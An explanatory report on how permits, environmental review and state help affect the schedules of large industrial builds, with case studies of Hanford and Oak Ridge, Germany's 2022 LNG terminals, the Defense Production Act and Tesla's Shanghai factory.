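# Permitting shortcuts and state help in fast industrial construction

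## How approvals enter a construction schedule

A company that wants to build a large factory, power plant or data centre needs approvals from several public authorities before it can start, and often more before it can run the finished plant. These approvals include building permits, air permits and environmental reviews. They take time, and governments have sometimes spared particular projects some or all of the wait. During the Second World War, the US government used war powers to build the plants of the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs. Shanghai's authorities acted almost as a partner in Tesla's car factory there. The German state of Brandenburg let Tesla start building a second factory, near Berlin, before ruling on its permit. Around Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's AI company xAI ran gas turbines for its data centres without air permits.

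All of these builds were fast and had help, but it is harder to establish how much of the speed came from the help, because the builders also had money and were in a hurry. The same uncertainty applies to an AI-directed buildout, meaning a large construction programme in which AI systems do most of the design, purchasing and site direction. If engineering takes less time, whether approvals become the main delay depends on where they fall in the schedule.

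### What a plant needs before it builds and before it runs

Buying a site from a private owner usually requires no official consent, but a sale by a city or public agency normally needs a vote. In China the state owns urban land and local governments sell the right to use it for a fixed term, so the land deal is itself a government decision. Zoning rules then determine what can be built there. In the United States, cities and counties write these rules, and a plant on land already zoned for heavy industry may need no new decision. Otherwise the owner has to ask the local council or zoning board for a change, usually at a public hearing, and neighbours who lose there can go to court.

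The local building department issues the building permit after checking the drawings against structural, fire and electrical codes. Most disputes at this stage are between the department and the applicant, though neighbours can sometimes appeal.

Air permits involve more people. Under the Clean Air Act, certain stationary sources of pollution must get a permit before construction begins, through a programme called New Source Review, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). State and local agencies issue most of these permits. A permit typically sets what the owner may build, what the plant may emit and how the owner may operate it, according to Beckett (2025), in *EPA Signals Case-By-Case Guidance and Pending Rule Change*. Opponents can comment on the draft and appeal against the final permit. If a company builds without a permit, private parties can bring a citizen suit,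 a lawsuit in which they enforce the law themselves.

A plant that discharges into a river needs a permit, usually from the state, and a builder who fills in wetlands may need one from the US Army Corps of Engineers. Landowners and environmental groups can challenge either permit in court.

A grid connection is arranged mostly through a contract with the utility. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, then builds whatever is missing while the customer waits. State utility commissions supervise the terms, and customers and landowners can object to costs or new power lines before them. A government can speed up the study, but the customer still has to wait for the transformer to be delivered.

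Consent to operate comes last and varies most. An ordinary factory needs a certificate of occupancy from the building department after inspection. A nuclear reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A large source of air pollution needs an operating permit as well as a construction permit, although US law generally gives a new plant a year after start-up to apply for the operating permit.

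No single American office can exempt a project from every permitting requirement. The Congressional Research Service notes in *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026) that dozens of federal statutes grant permitting powers, and that a project with every federal authorisation may still need state or local ones.

### Environmental review

An environmental review is a study of a project's environmental effects that authorities must consider before deciding whether to approve it, usually with public comment. The main US law requiring one is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), enacted in 1969. It applies when a federal agency takes a "major federal action", which can include issuing a permit to a private company or funding its project. NEPA generally doesn't cover a factory on private land that needs only state and local permits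 and takes no federal money. Congress has also exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act, so an air permit alone does not trigger a NEPA review.

NEPA governs procedure, so an agency may find that a project would cause serious harm and approve it anyway. Completing the review does not grant the permit, but the agency may be unable to issue the permit until the review is complete. The review therefore affects the schedule like any other approval.

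There are three levels, which the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) sets out:

- A categorical exclusion covers types of action that normally have no significant effect. The agency writes no detailed study.
- An environmental assessment tests whether the effects will be significant. The statute sets limits of one year and 75 pages.
- An environmental impact statement is the full study, for actions with significant effects. It must consider reasonable alternatives, and the limits are generally two years and 150 to 300 pages.

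About 95% or more of federal actions subject to NEPA have historically ended in exclusions, about 4% in assessments and 1% or less in full statements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Opponents have litigated fewer than 1%. These figures are a poor guide to a very large plant because they cover more than 100,000 actions a year, many of them routine. A large plant that needs federal consent is a likely candidate for a full statement, and plaintiffs challenge full statements more often than exclusions or assessments.

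The deadlines are also less strict than they look, because the lead agency can extend them. Since 2023, a project's sponsor has been able to sue over a missed deadline. The court then sets a new one, normally no more than 90 days away, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. But when the mining company Signal Peak Energy sued in February 2024 over a review that was still under way, the judge ruled the case premature, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency finished the statement in June 2025.

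After a project is approved, people with a concrete interest in the outcome, and groups that represent them, can ask a federal court to set the approval aside. If they win, the court ordinarily nullifies it. They had six years to file unless a specific statute set a shorter limit. The House Natural Resources Committee (2025), in a memo that argued for changing the law, reported that lawsuits over a full environmental impact statement lasted 4.2 years on average. A builder can therefore lose a permit after spending a billion dollars in reliance on it.

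### The critical path

Planners represent a project as a network of tasks, some of which cannot start until others finish. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks, and its length sets the earliest finishing date. *Best Practice 6*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guidance, illustrates this with the interior of a house. Flooring takes six days, then kitchen cabinets take two and plumbing fixtures three, for a total of eleven days. Laundry-room cabinets take one day and can go in during the kitchen work, so they can slip by a day without delaying the finish. That spare day is called float. The kitchen cabinets have no float, so delaying them by a day delays the whole job by a day.

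Waiving an approval therefore saves only as much time as the approval was delaying completion, which can be much less than the time the approval takes.

Suppose a plant needs an approval that takes 12 months, and the building, which takes another 12 months to construct, cannot be started until the approval is granted. The company orders its equipment on day one, and the equipment takes 20 months to arrive. Installation takes 2 months and needs both the finished building and the equipment. The building is finished at month 24 and the plant is ready at month 26. If no approval were needed, the building would be finished at month 12, but the equipment would still arrive at month 20, so the plant would be ready at month 22, only 4 months sooner.

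Suppose AI cuts construction time for the building to 6 months and equipment delivery to 10. If the approval is still required, the building is ready at month 18 and the plant at month 20. If it is waived, the equipment arrives at month 10 and the plant is ready at month 12. The waiver now saves 8 months, or 40% of the schedule, up from about 15%. In this example, approvals matter more as engineering gets faster.

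Write A for the approval time, B for building and E for equipment. The saving is then:

max(A + B, E) − max(B, E)

Installation drops out because it comes last either way. When equipment takes longer than building, as it does here, the saving equals A minus the gap between E and B, or zero if the gap is larger than A. The gap was 8 months at first and 4 after the speed-up. So the result depends on that gap shrinking, and it need not shrink. Suppose AI speeds up the building work on site, while turbines and transformers still come from other companies' factories with long order books:

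| Case (months) | Finish with approval | Finish without | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 12, equipment 20 | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| Building 6, equipment 10 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Building 6, equipment still 20 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

In the last row the approval has dropped off the critical path altogether. Faster engineering has made it matter less.

The example also assumes that the approval takes 12 months however good the application is, that nothing else, such as the grid connection, is slower than the tasks listed, and that the company is willing to order equipment before it knows whether it may build. If its lenders forbid early orders, the equipment must wait for the approval too, and the waiver saves the full 12 months at either engineering speed (22 months instead of 34, or 12 instead of 24).

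Partial help can shorten a schedule as much as a complete waiver. In the original schedule, cutting the approval from 12 months to 8 brings the finish down to month 22, and any further cut gains nothing because the project is then waiting for the equipment. Letting the company build while the authority deliberates, with the approval due only before installation, also gives month 22. With the faster engineering, the project takes 14 months under that arrangement, compared with 12 under a full waiver and 20 under the ordinary procedure. GAO notes that the critical path changes as tasks shrink or slip, and that an important task is not necessarily a critical one. A permit can therefore cause years of public argument without affecting the opening date.

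### Comparing build times

Claims that a company built a plant "in N days" usually leave out which events started and ended the count. The count could start with, for example, the announcement, the land deal, the permit or groundbreaking, and end with the first product or full output. Full output can come long after the first product, since a company can make its first product on one unfinished production line.

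The choice of starting point can reverse a comparison. In the original example, when the schedule includes the approval, the company breaks ground at month 12 and finishes at month 26, so counting from groundbreaking, it "built the plant in 14 months". Without the approval, it breaks ground on day one and finishes at month 22. The second project is ready four months sooner but looks eight months slower, because its wait for equipment falls after groundbreaking.

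A comparison of two builds should state its start and end points and use the same ones for both. To capture the effect of state help, it has to start before the company applies for its first approval and end after the company receives the last approval it needs to operate. Counting from the permit leaves out the wait for it, which the government may have shortened. Existing structures on the site also matter, because a company that moves into an empty factory gets a building, its zoning and perhaps a power line.

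### Five kinds of state help

Governments shorten the wait for approvals in five main ways. In an emergency override, a government uses war or crisis powers to set ordinary approvals aside. In state sponsorship, it partners with one project and supplies land, credit, utilities and coordinated approvals. A provisional approval lets a company start building at its own risk before the final decision. In non-enforcement, officials treat a project as exempt from a permit or take no action when it lacks one. General acceleration changes laws or procedures to shorten approval for a whole class of projects.

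Permitting shortcuts and state help vary in whether the duty to obtain approval is removed, postponed or ignored, whether one project benefits or all do, and who bears the risk if the help is withdrawn.

| Kind of help | The duty | Who benefits | Who bears the risk of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency override | Removed while the powers last | Projects the government selects | Mainly the state, if it owns or pays for the plant |
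| State sponsorship | Remains, but officials meet it quickly | One project | State and company, which have both sunk money in the site |
| Provisional approval | Postponed | One project at a time | The builder |
| Non-enforcement | Ignored, or read as not applying | Usually one project | The builder, who may face penalties or a shutdown |
| General acceleration | Reduced, or removed for some projects | Every project in the class | Mostly applicants still waiting for a decision |

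State sponsorship doesn't fit the first question well, because the company still obtains its permits and the state helps by making its offices work faster and coordinate better. Non-enforcement covers two different situations. An official may declare in writing that a permit is unnecessary, which gives the builder something to show a court, or may say nothing, which does not. In either case, a citizen suit can still be filed, and the neighbours bear the pollution until it is decided.

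A measure can also combine general acceleration with provisional approval. Federal air rules have traditionally barred work of a "permanent nature" before the permit, according to LexBlog. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, a rule proposed in 2026, would let owners waiting for a permit build the parts of a plant that emit nothing. The change is general acceleration because it would apply to every large new source, but like a provisional approval, it leaves the risk with the owner. The law firm Stites & Harbison, in *EPA Proposes to Revise the Begin Actual Construction Definition*, warns that early work could be wasted if permitting problems end the project, and that an owner might have to demolish part of it if the final permit calls for a different design.

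A legislature can shift that risk by statute. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed in December 2026, allows 150 days for many legal challenges to federal approvals, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). It also prevents future administrations from revoking permits that earlier ones granted, a provision some Democrats criticised, CBS News reported in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. That protection may be worth more than a faster decision to a company about to order equipment, because a permit that the next government can cancel is weak security for a loan.

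## Emergency powers that override ordinary approval

When the US Army took on the Manhattan Project in 1942, Congress had already given the government wartime powers over land and materials. The Army paid for the plants out of military appropriations and owned them, so it had no lenders to satisfy. The Manhattan District of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the work under General Leslie Groves. Its two large production sites were Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, where the chemical company DuPont built reactors to make plutonium.

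### Taking the land

Governments in the United States can take private land for public use if they pay fair compensation. The condemnation suits they use to do this can be slow because the two sides argue over the price. *Basic Data on Land Acquisition* (1943), an Army briefing paper on Hanford, cites the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which authorised the Secretary of War to buy or condemn any real property. The Act let the Army take possession once it had filed suit and leave the price to a jury, so owners kept the right to be paid but could no longer hold up the work.

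The Army used this power at Oak Ridge. The War Department normally bought land by agreement, but the Manhattan District chose condemnation because it needed to occupy the first plant areas at once, according to its volume on the Tennessee site. The initial directive went out on 29 September 1942, less than two weeks after Groves took command. The site came to about 58,000 acres, and about 3,000 people had to leave, some with only weeks' notice.

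Hanford was much larger, at about 428,000 acres in more than 3,200 tracts. The Army had looked for remote, cheap land with plenty of water and electric power. Most of the site was poor grazing land, and the federal government already owned a sixth of it. The Army planned to buy the centre of the site and the town of Richland, lease a ring of land around the centre, and control the approaches through agreements that restricted what owners could do there. Most of the dates below come from the Manhattan District's own history of the Hanford purchases.

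| Date | Event at Hanford |
|---|---|
| 2 January 1943 | The Army completes its preliminary site report |
| 8 February 1943 | The Secretary of War orders the land acquired |
| 23 February 1943 | A federal judge grants possession |
| 28 April 1943 | Residents must leave the areas needed first |
| 5 July 1943 | The Army expels the remaining owners from the land it is buying |
| 27 August 1943 | Crews break ground for the B Reactor's cooling plant |
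| 7 October 1943 | The first trial over land prices begins |
| 26 September 1944 | The B Reactor sustains its first chain reaction |
| 31 December 1946 | 237 condemnation cases remain unsettled |

The reactor took just under 21 months from site report to first chain reaction. Within two days the reaction stopped, because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing too many neutrons. DuPont did not bring the reactor to full power until February 1945.

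The judge granted possession six months before anyone broke ground for the cooling plant. The Army and DuPont thought large-scale construction unlikely before the summer of 1943, according to *Hanford Site Acquisition*, a history from the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Apart from certain key tracts, the land did not have to be empty for nearly half a year. The possession order could have come later without delaying construction, since DuPont was still designing the reactor.

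The Army used the spare months to try to limit opposition. It held back the formal declarations that transfer title, tried to buy tracts by agreement, and let farmers stay to harvest. The delay raised the price of the land. Appraisers had valued the farms as of 23 February, when the crops were dormant, but the Justice Department decided that values should follow the later taking date and include the crops, and the 1943 harvest was exceptional. Owners in two irrigation districts already had organisations, which became centres of opposition. After the July expulsion, prisoners from a federal penitentiary brought in much of the crop, which further angered the former owners.

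Complaints reached Washington while the administration was worried about food shortages. At a Cabinet meeting on 17 June 1943, President Roosevelt asked whether the plant could move elsewhere. Groves told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that no other site in the country would do as well, and Stimson reassured the President. The Army had a court order for the land, but it still needed the President's support to build there.

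Over 200 cases about the price of the land were still open at the end of 1946, more than two years after the reactor started. In some cases, juries awarded more than the owners' own witnesses had claimed. If the Army had needed to settle every price before building, at that pace the plant would have missed the war. But the Army could have paid more to settle sooner, and many tracts lay far from any reactor, so this comparison probably overstates how much time the Army saved by building first. Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the site, did settle out of court to save time, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

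Owners had to wait for payment under this arrangement. The War Department's *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington*, a memorandum on about 2,000 tracts, reports that the Army had bought 683 directly and paid for them. It had taken about 1,200 more through the court and made partial payments on 226 of these, or 18%, not counting final payments. The Manhattan District attributed much of the delay to the court, which insisted on completely clear titles before releasing money.

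In its history, the District also blames biased juries and defends its appraisers on nearly every point. The District was a party to the dispute, and not everyone in government agreed with it. Norman Littell, the Assistant Attorney General in charge of land cases, told the court in October 1944 that his department would re-examine the appraisals on 771 unsettled tracts. He lost his post the next month. The District complained of "fantastic" values, yet OSTI puts the final cost of the land at not much above the original estimate of $5.1 million.

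### How Groves won the AAA rating

Materials were harder to get than land. In 1942 the War Production Board controlled American industry through priority ratings, which manufacturers had to follow when scheduling orders. The Manhattan Project received an AA-3 rating in July 1942, the same as other war construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft and rubber. According to the Manhattan District (1947) volume on priorities, the modest rating also helped to hide the importance of the work.

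Groves wanted access to the AAA rating, which outranked all others. *Don Wilson Gets the Groves Treatment*, a popular retelling that misnames the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, describes Groves drafting the letter of approval himself and Nelson refusing to sign it. Groves later recalled that he changed Nelson's mind by threatening to tell Roosevelt that the project should be abandoned because the board would not cooperate. In a 1965 interview (Nuclear Museum, *James B. Conant's Interview*), James Conant, the Harvard president who helped oversee the project, described winning the rating as a turning point.

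On 26 September 1942, Groves obtained authority to assign a AAA rating to individual items that would not otherwise arrive in time, but not to the whole project. The board at first wanted a detailed justification for each item, which secrecy made impossible, so the two sides agreed that a single liaison officer in Washington would issue the ratings and report each one within 24 hours. The District described this as the only delegation of its kind.

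Early in 1943, the project urgently needed $5 million worth of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already had an AA-1 priority rating. An AA-3 order would have waited behind nearly all of them, so the District raised it to AAA.

By March 1946 the District had issued a little over $77 million in AAA certificates. The whole project cost about $2 billion, so the top rating covered roughly 4% of the spending. Those purchases could still determine the schedule if other work was waiting for the parts. The District's general rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944, as the ratings of other construction projects rose too.

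The District also relied on thousands of directives, which were written orders to particular manufacturers about what to make and when to deliver it. In September 1944 the board issued one to the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that supplied Hanford's electricity. It required Bonneville to serve Hanford before any other customer in an emergency, regardless of its contracts, but no such emergency arose.

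### Labour, rival programmes and secrecy

A rating moved an order up the queue at a factory that could already make the product, but it did not add machinists or copper. Allis-Chalmers, which was making blowers for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, fell behind in 1943 and again in early 1944. In April 1944 the District gave $2.5 million worth of blowers a AAA rating. By July the company was still going to miss its schedule, and an overriding directive did not fix the problem. In August officials ordered about 300 machinists moved from the company's main plant. The new schedule for the remaining 4,880 blowers ran until March 1945.

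So many workers left Hanford's remote camp that DuPont hired more than 90,000 people for a construction workforce that peaked at about 45,000. The government could steer workers towards the project and defer some of them from military service, but it could not make civilians stay. Vincent Jones's official Army history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) has a chapter on labour turnover, the draft and work stoppages.

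The top rating, AAA, also became less effective when too many orders carried it. At Thordarson Electric in Chicago, more than 100 of the District's orders were rated AAA at once, and each contractor told the company that its own job was the most important in the war. The District eventually had to schedule almost all of the factory's output for about a year. Between October 1944 and February 1945, the District accounted for 41% of the value of all AAA ratings in the country. This delayed other war programmes, and the production board and the Army's supply command complained repeatedly.

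The District sometimes found a substitute instead of displacing someone else. The electromagnets at Oak Ridge needed more copper than the country could spare from making shells, so the Treasury lent about 14,700 tons of silver to replace it. When the Los Alamos laboratory needed 70 machine tools and manufacturers quoted four to six months, officers found them at an aircraft factory whose contracts the Navy was cancelling. One officer stayed there so nobody else could take them. These solutions depended on staff and money as much as on legal power.

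Secrecy spared the project public argument about the plants' purpose, but it also caused delays. At Hanford, it allowed a rumour to spread that the government was seizing farms for DuPont's benefit. During a gas shortage in the winter of 1944–45, officials ranked factories by their importance to the war, and they ranked several of the District's essential suppliers too low because nobody could explain what those suppliers were making. When the government embargoed non-essential rail traffic in the East, the District had to certify its railway cars case by case. It reported no delays from the embargo once it had set up a special procedure.

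### The people who left and the waste that stayed

About 1,500 people lived in the Hanford area, nearly all of them dependent on farming or ranching. That count leaves out people who used the land without owning any of it. The Wanapum, who had never signed a treaty with the United States and held no deeds, fished and camped along this stretch of the Columbia River. The Yakama, Umatilla and Nez Perce had treaty rights from 1855 to fish in the region. In a passage on transport, the Manhattan District wrote that closing the river to traffic "created no hardship". The Army let the Wanapum return under escort to fish for a time, then ended the arrangement. Condemnation suits compensate people with a legal interest in the property, so the Wanapum could get little from them.

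The Army had no environmental review to override when it built Hanford. NEPA and the main federal laws on air permits, water discharges and hazardous waste came more than 25 years later. Hanford's operators returned cooling water to the Columbia River and stored the most radioactive waste in underground tanks that they regarded as temporary.

The Energy Department estimated in 2025 that completing the Hanford cleanup would cost about $364 billion to $589 billion and take decades. Only part of that cost is due to wartime haste, because Hanford produced plutonium until 1987 and most of the waste dates from the Cold War, when the government had time to choose differently. A review like NEPA's would have required the government to state before construction where the waste would go, though it would not have forbidden the plant.

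### Germany's LNG terminals in 2022

Germany used a much more limited override in peacetime. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about half of its gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled until it can travel by ship. In May it enacted the LNG Acceleration Act, officially the *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2022). The Act covered only the projects listed in its annex, and for those it changed the ordinary procedure in four ways:

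- **Environmental review.** Authorities had to skip the environmental impact assessment if faster approval could help to prevent or relieve a gas crisis.
- **Public access.** When an authority skipped the assessment, it had to publish the application and its draft decision beforehand, but only for four days.
- **Need.** Parliament itself declared the projects necessary and in the overriding public interest, so authorities did not have to decide that question each time.
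- **Lawsuits.** Challenges went directly to the Federal Administrative Court, and filing one did not stop construction.

The bill before the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, included no figure for companies' savings because authorities would decide on each waiver separately. Under the Act as amended in July 2023, most provisions were to expire at the end of June 2025.

The first terminal opened at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea. The energy company Uniper received permission to start early, and construction officially began on 4 July 2022, according to a company release carried by VesselFinder (2022). The state authority had not yet granted the final permit, so the project combined an emergency override with the kind of provisional approval that Tesla had used near Berlin. The first cargo arrived in mid-December, less than six months after construction began and about nine and a half months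 after Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that Germany would build LNG terminals.

That is very fast for a gas terminal, but Uniper did not have to build most of it. The tanks and the equipment that turns the liquid back into gas were on a ship, the *Höegh Esperanza*, completed in 2018 and chartered by the German government. The site already had a jetty for chemical tankers, which Uniper could extend. A new pipeline of about 26 kilometres connected the terminal to the gas network. Companies had also been planning a terminal there since the mid-2010s, and Uniper had dropped an earlier version when too few customers wanted to book capacity.

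The Act alone cannot explain the first terminal's speed, because other projects under it were slower. A second floating terminal at Wilhelmshaven, which needed a new jetty, did not begin commercial operation until August 2025. The developer of a terminal at Stade, near Hamburg, with tanks on land, broke ground only in 2024.

The emergency power was probably still necessary for the terminal to open in December. A ship was available and a jetty was in place, so little physical work remained that could overlap with an approval process. If an ordinary review had taken a year and construction had had to wait for it, the terminal would have missed the winter, however quickly Uniper built. At Hanford, by contrast, the land was legally available months before the builders needed most of it.

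The courts upheld the German approach in early cases. In June 2023 the Federal Administrative Court dismissed a suit by the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH) against the Wilhelmshaven pipeline. In a later case over a pipeline for another terminal, the court refused DUH's urgent application and accepted that a gas shortage still justified the waiver, according to Aussiedlerbote's *No environmental impact assessment for LNG terminal*. The waiver depended on there being a shortage, and a ruling on an urgent application is provisional.

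European law was the more serious obstacle. EU rules require an environmental assessment for many large projects but let member states exempt a specific project in exceptional cases. Martin Kment, a law professor at Augsburg, wrote an article on whether the German waiver fits that exception. Ziehm (2023), in a legal opinion that DUH published, argued that it does not and that large parts of the Act breach EU law. She also warned that allowing construction to start on limited information could result in unlawful construction that is hard to undo. DUH was the main opponent of the terminals, so the opinion is an advocate's case, but the warning applies to any early start, because a court will find it hard to order the removal of a terminal that is already supplying gas in winter.

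### What the Defense Production Act allows

The United States kept part of its wartime system. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and perform them ahead of others, much as the War Production Board did with its ratings. It also lets the government lend money, buy products and subsidise factories to expand the supply of goods needed for national defence, which the Act defines to include energy production. The government can also use the Act to demand information from industry.

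The Defense Production Act does not waive the Clean Air Act, NEPA or state and local permits. If a company delays a customer's order to fill a federal one, the Act protects it from liability to that customer, but it does not protect a plant that runs without an air permit. The Act originally let the government requisition property and condemn land, but Congress allowed those powers to lapse in 1953. The government can still condemn land under other statutes. Powers to relax permitting in an emergency also come from outside the Act, as with the energy emergency that President Trump declared in 2025. An appeal to national security, such as the one made for xAI's turbines, is not an order under the Act.

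By late 2026 presidents had used the Defense Production Act for power supply and AI, but none of the following orders gave anyone permission to build. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, Presidents Clinton and Bush ordered gas suppliers to keep selling to a utility that was close to bankruptcy. In June 2022 President Biden issued a set of orders that authorised support for making transformers and other grid equipment, although the first awards under them went to heat-pump factories. In October 2023 he used the Act's power to collect information to require developers of the most capable AI models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

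A priority order could still speed up the construction of a data centre or power plant if the developer was waiting for a transformer, but not if it was waiting for an air permit. The order would work by making another customer wait longer, as it did at General Electric in 1943. In peacetime, that customer might be a utility replacing equipment after a storm.

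## The state as sponsor of the Shanghai Tesla factory

Tesla built Gigafactory Shanghai, its first car factory outside the United States, without any emergency law. The plant stands in Lingang, a development zone on the city's south-eastern coast. Shanghai's city government wanted the factory, and its offices supplied cleared land and dealt with the permits quickly. The state-owned utility laid a power line, and Chinese banks offered cheap loans. In return, Tesla accepted investment and tax targets.

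Tesla had its own reason to hurry, because China charged a 25% import duty on its cars, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. The company expected to need about two years to start production (Liao, 2018, *Tesla Buys Discounted Land for Shanghai Gigafactory*), but it took about one.

### From the agreement to the first cars

Tesla and Shanghai were in talks well before most accounts begin. Morris (2017) reported in *Tesla Reaches Deal to Build Factory in China* that the two sides had reached an agreement, nine months before they signed their memorandum.

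| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Press reports describe an agreement between Tesla and Shanghai |
| April 2018 | China announces that foreign companies may own electric-car factories outright |
| 10 May 2018 | Tesla registers a Shanghai company |
| 10 July 2018 | Tesla and the city sign a memorandum of cooperation |
| 17 October 2018 | Tesla signs the land contract |
| 12 December 2018 | Deadline for the city to hand over the cleared site |
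| 7 January 2019 | Tesla breaks ground |
| March 2019 | Chinese banks agree the first construction loan |
| 19 August 2019 | Officials issue the first acceptance certificate for finished work |
| 17 October 2019 | The main power line opens, and the industry ministry names Tesla among the carmakers it will license |
| 23 October 2019 | Tesla announces trial production of complete cars |
| November 2019 | The ministry formally grants the production licence |
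| End of December 2019 | Tesla delivers the first cars |

Tesla delivered its first cars just under 12 months after groundbreaking, but more than 14 months after the land contract and nearly 18 months after the memorandum.

### The 168 working days

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that connecting the factory to power took 168 working days, counted from Tesla's formal application for a power supply until electricity first flowed through the new 220-kilovolt line. Two trade reports from 18 October 2019, *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Powers Up* (Zhang, 2019) and *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt* (Monika, 2019), repeat the figure with the same meaning. Many accounts mistakenly give it as the time Tesla took to build the factory. The article in Bloomberg Businessweek correctly ends the count at the power connection, but its subheading describes Tesla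 going "from permits to a finished plant" in that time.

The plant was still unfinished in October, and its first power line supplied an eighth of the electricity it would eventually need. The 168 working days come to nearly eight calendar months, so Tesla applied in February 2019, after it had broken ground. State Grid, the state-owned utility, said the project took six months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's Chinese plant gets hooked up to State Grid power supply*, perhaps because it counted from a later start.

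The power connection may still have saved Tesla more time than any other help it received. State Grid laid about 17 kilometres of ducts and 55 kilometres of cable. Xinhua reported that the job took half as long as the average for Shanghai projects of its size and a third less time than the previous fastest. At the average pace, the power would have arrived around June 2020, and at the previous record pace, around February 2020.

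The factory seems to have been nearly ready for the power line when the line opened. In August, State Grid had expected to finish by the end of September, according to Yicai Global's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory to Connect to Power Grid by End of September*, and Tesla announced trial production within a week of the actual opening. If a smaller temporary supply would not have been enough, State Grid's speed brought production forward by four to eight months. That estimate depends on Xinhua's comparisons, and Tesla could have applied earlier if it had expected a longer wait.

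### Ownership, land and loans

Foreign carmakers in China had long needed a local partner that held at least half of the business. The government dropped that rule for electric cars in 2018, and Tesla was the first company to benefit, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). Tesla therefore didn't have to find a partner and negotiate over technology and control before doing almost everything else. The time this saved is hard to estimate, since Tesla might not have built in China at all under the old rule. The change was open to any foreign carmaker, but the rest of the state's help went to this one project.

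Tesla got the land through a public sale with a predictable winner. In August 2018 the Lingang development authority wrote a letter confirming that Tesla would take part in the sale of a particular plot, and the letter already named the project as Tesla's Gigafactory. Tesla then agreed to pay 973 million yuan ($141 million) for the right to use about 86 hectares for 50 years. That was the starting price, according to the Pudong government's *Tesla purchases land for plant in Shanghai* (2018), so no rival had bid it up. Liao put the price at less than half the Shanghai average for industrial land. The real discount was probably smaller, because Lingang is on the far edge of the city, where land would be cheaper anyway.

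The timing of the land handover mattered more to the schedule than the price did. The Shanghai Planning and Land Resource Administration Bureau's *Grant Contract for State-owned Construction Land Use Right in Shanghai City* (2018) required the city to test the soil and groundwater before signing and to deliver the plot cleared within 40 working days. For each day it was late, the city owed Tesla 0.1% of the money paid. The district had also already improved the infrastructure around the site. The state owned the land in Lingang and wanted the factory, whereas the US Army had needed a court order against thousands of landowners at Hanford.

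The loans were generous, but they probably sped up the build less than people assume. Tesla (2019) disclosed in its second-quarter report that a group of lenders in China had agreed in March to provide up to 3.5 billion yuan. Tesla pledged no collateral, and the lenders had no claim on the parent company's assets. The interest rate was 90% of the central bank's one-year rate, or about 3.9%, while Tesla was paying 5.3% on bonds due in 2025.

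By the end of June, almost six months into construction, Tesla had drawn only about 5% of that loan. It had raised about $2.7 billion in May by selling shares and convertible bonds. Two more loans followed in December 2019, of up to 9 billion yuan for the factory and up to 2.25 billion yuan for working capital, according to Tesla's annual report (2019). They helped pay for the factory and its expansion, but trial production had already started, so they came too late to speed up the first phase. The March loan could have helped even without being spent, because a company that knows it can pay is able to order machinery earlier.

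### Permits in stages

Officials can permit a large factory in parts instead of waiting for a complete set of drawings, so crews can pour foundations for one workshop while engineers design the next. The time saved equals the time that design and construction overlap. If the later design does not fit the foundations, the builder has to redo them.

Tesla broke ground in Shanghai 26 days after the deadline for handing over the site, which is very little time for a full round of design approvals. The timing suggests that officials either checked plans before Tesla had the land or let it start with only part of the design approved, unless the groundbreaking ceremony came some weeks before serious work.

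Officials also appear to have accepted the finished work in parts. They issued the first acceptance certificate within three days of Tesla's application, a local record, according to Global Times' *Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai receives first comprehensive acceptance certificate* (2019). The main power line opened two months later, so a slower inspection might not have delayed Tesla, unless crews needed the certificate before they could install machinery.

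Dixon's *Tesla Secures Manufacturing License For Gigafactory 3* describes the production licence as the final official hurdle before regular production. The ministry had named Tesla on its list of coming additions in October and formally added it in November. Tesla was then still building up from trial production, so it had the licence before it had many cars to sell.

### What Tesla owed in return

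Tesla's land contract set deadlines and targets, with a penalty for missing each one. Tesla backed the deadlines with a deposit of 20% of the land price, about 195 million yuan. The district would return it in three parts, when Tesla started building, finished building and began production.

| Tesla's duty | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|
| Start building by June 2019 and finish by June 2021 | Loss of half the relevant deposit, then all of it after six months. After a year, the city may take back the land |
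| Begin production by December 2021 | Loss of the site if the delay leads the city to end the contract |
| Invest 14.08 billion yuan | A payment equal to the missing share of the investment, applied to the land price |
| Generate 2.23 billion yuan a year in taxes by the end of 2023 | At 80% of the target or more, a payment of 20% of the shortfall. Below 80%, loss of the site |

The tax penalty rises suddenly. If the factory had generated 2 billion yuan in tax, Tesla would have owed 46 million. At 1.7 billion, it would have lost the factory, and the city would have refunded the share of the land price for the unused years and paid the remaining value of the buildings and fixtures.

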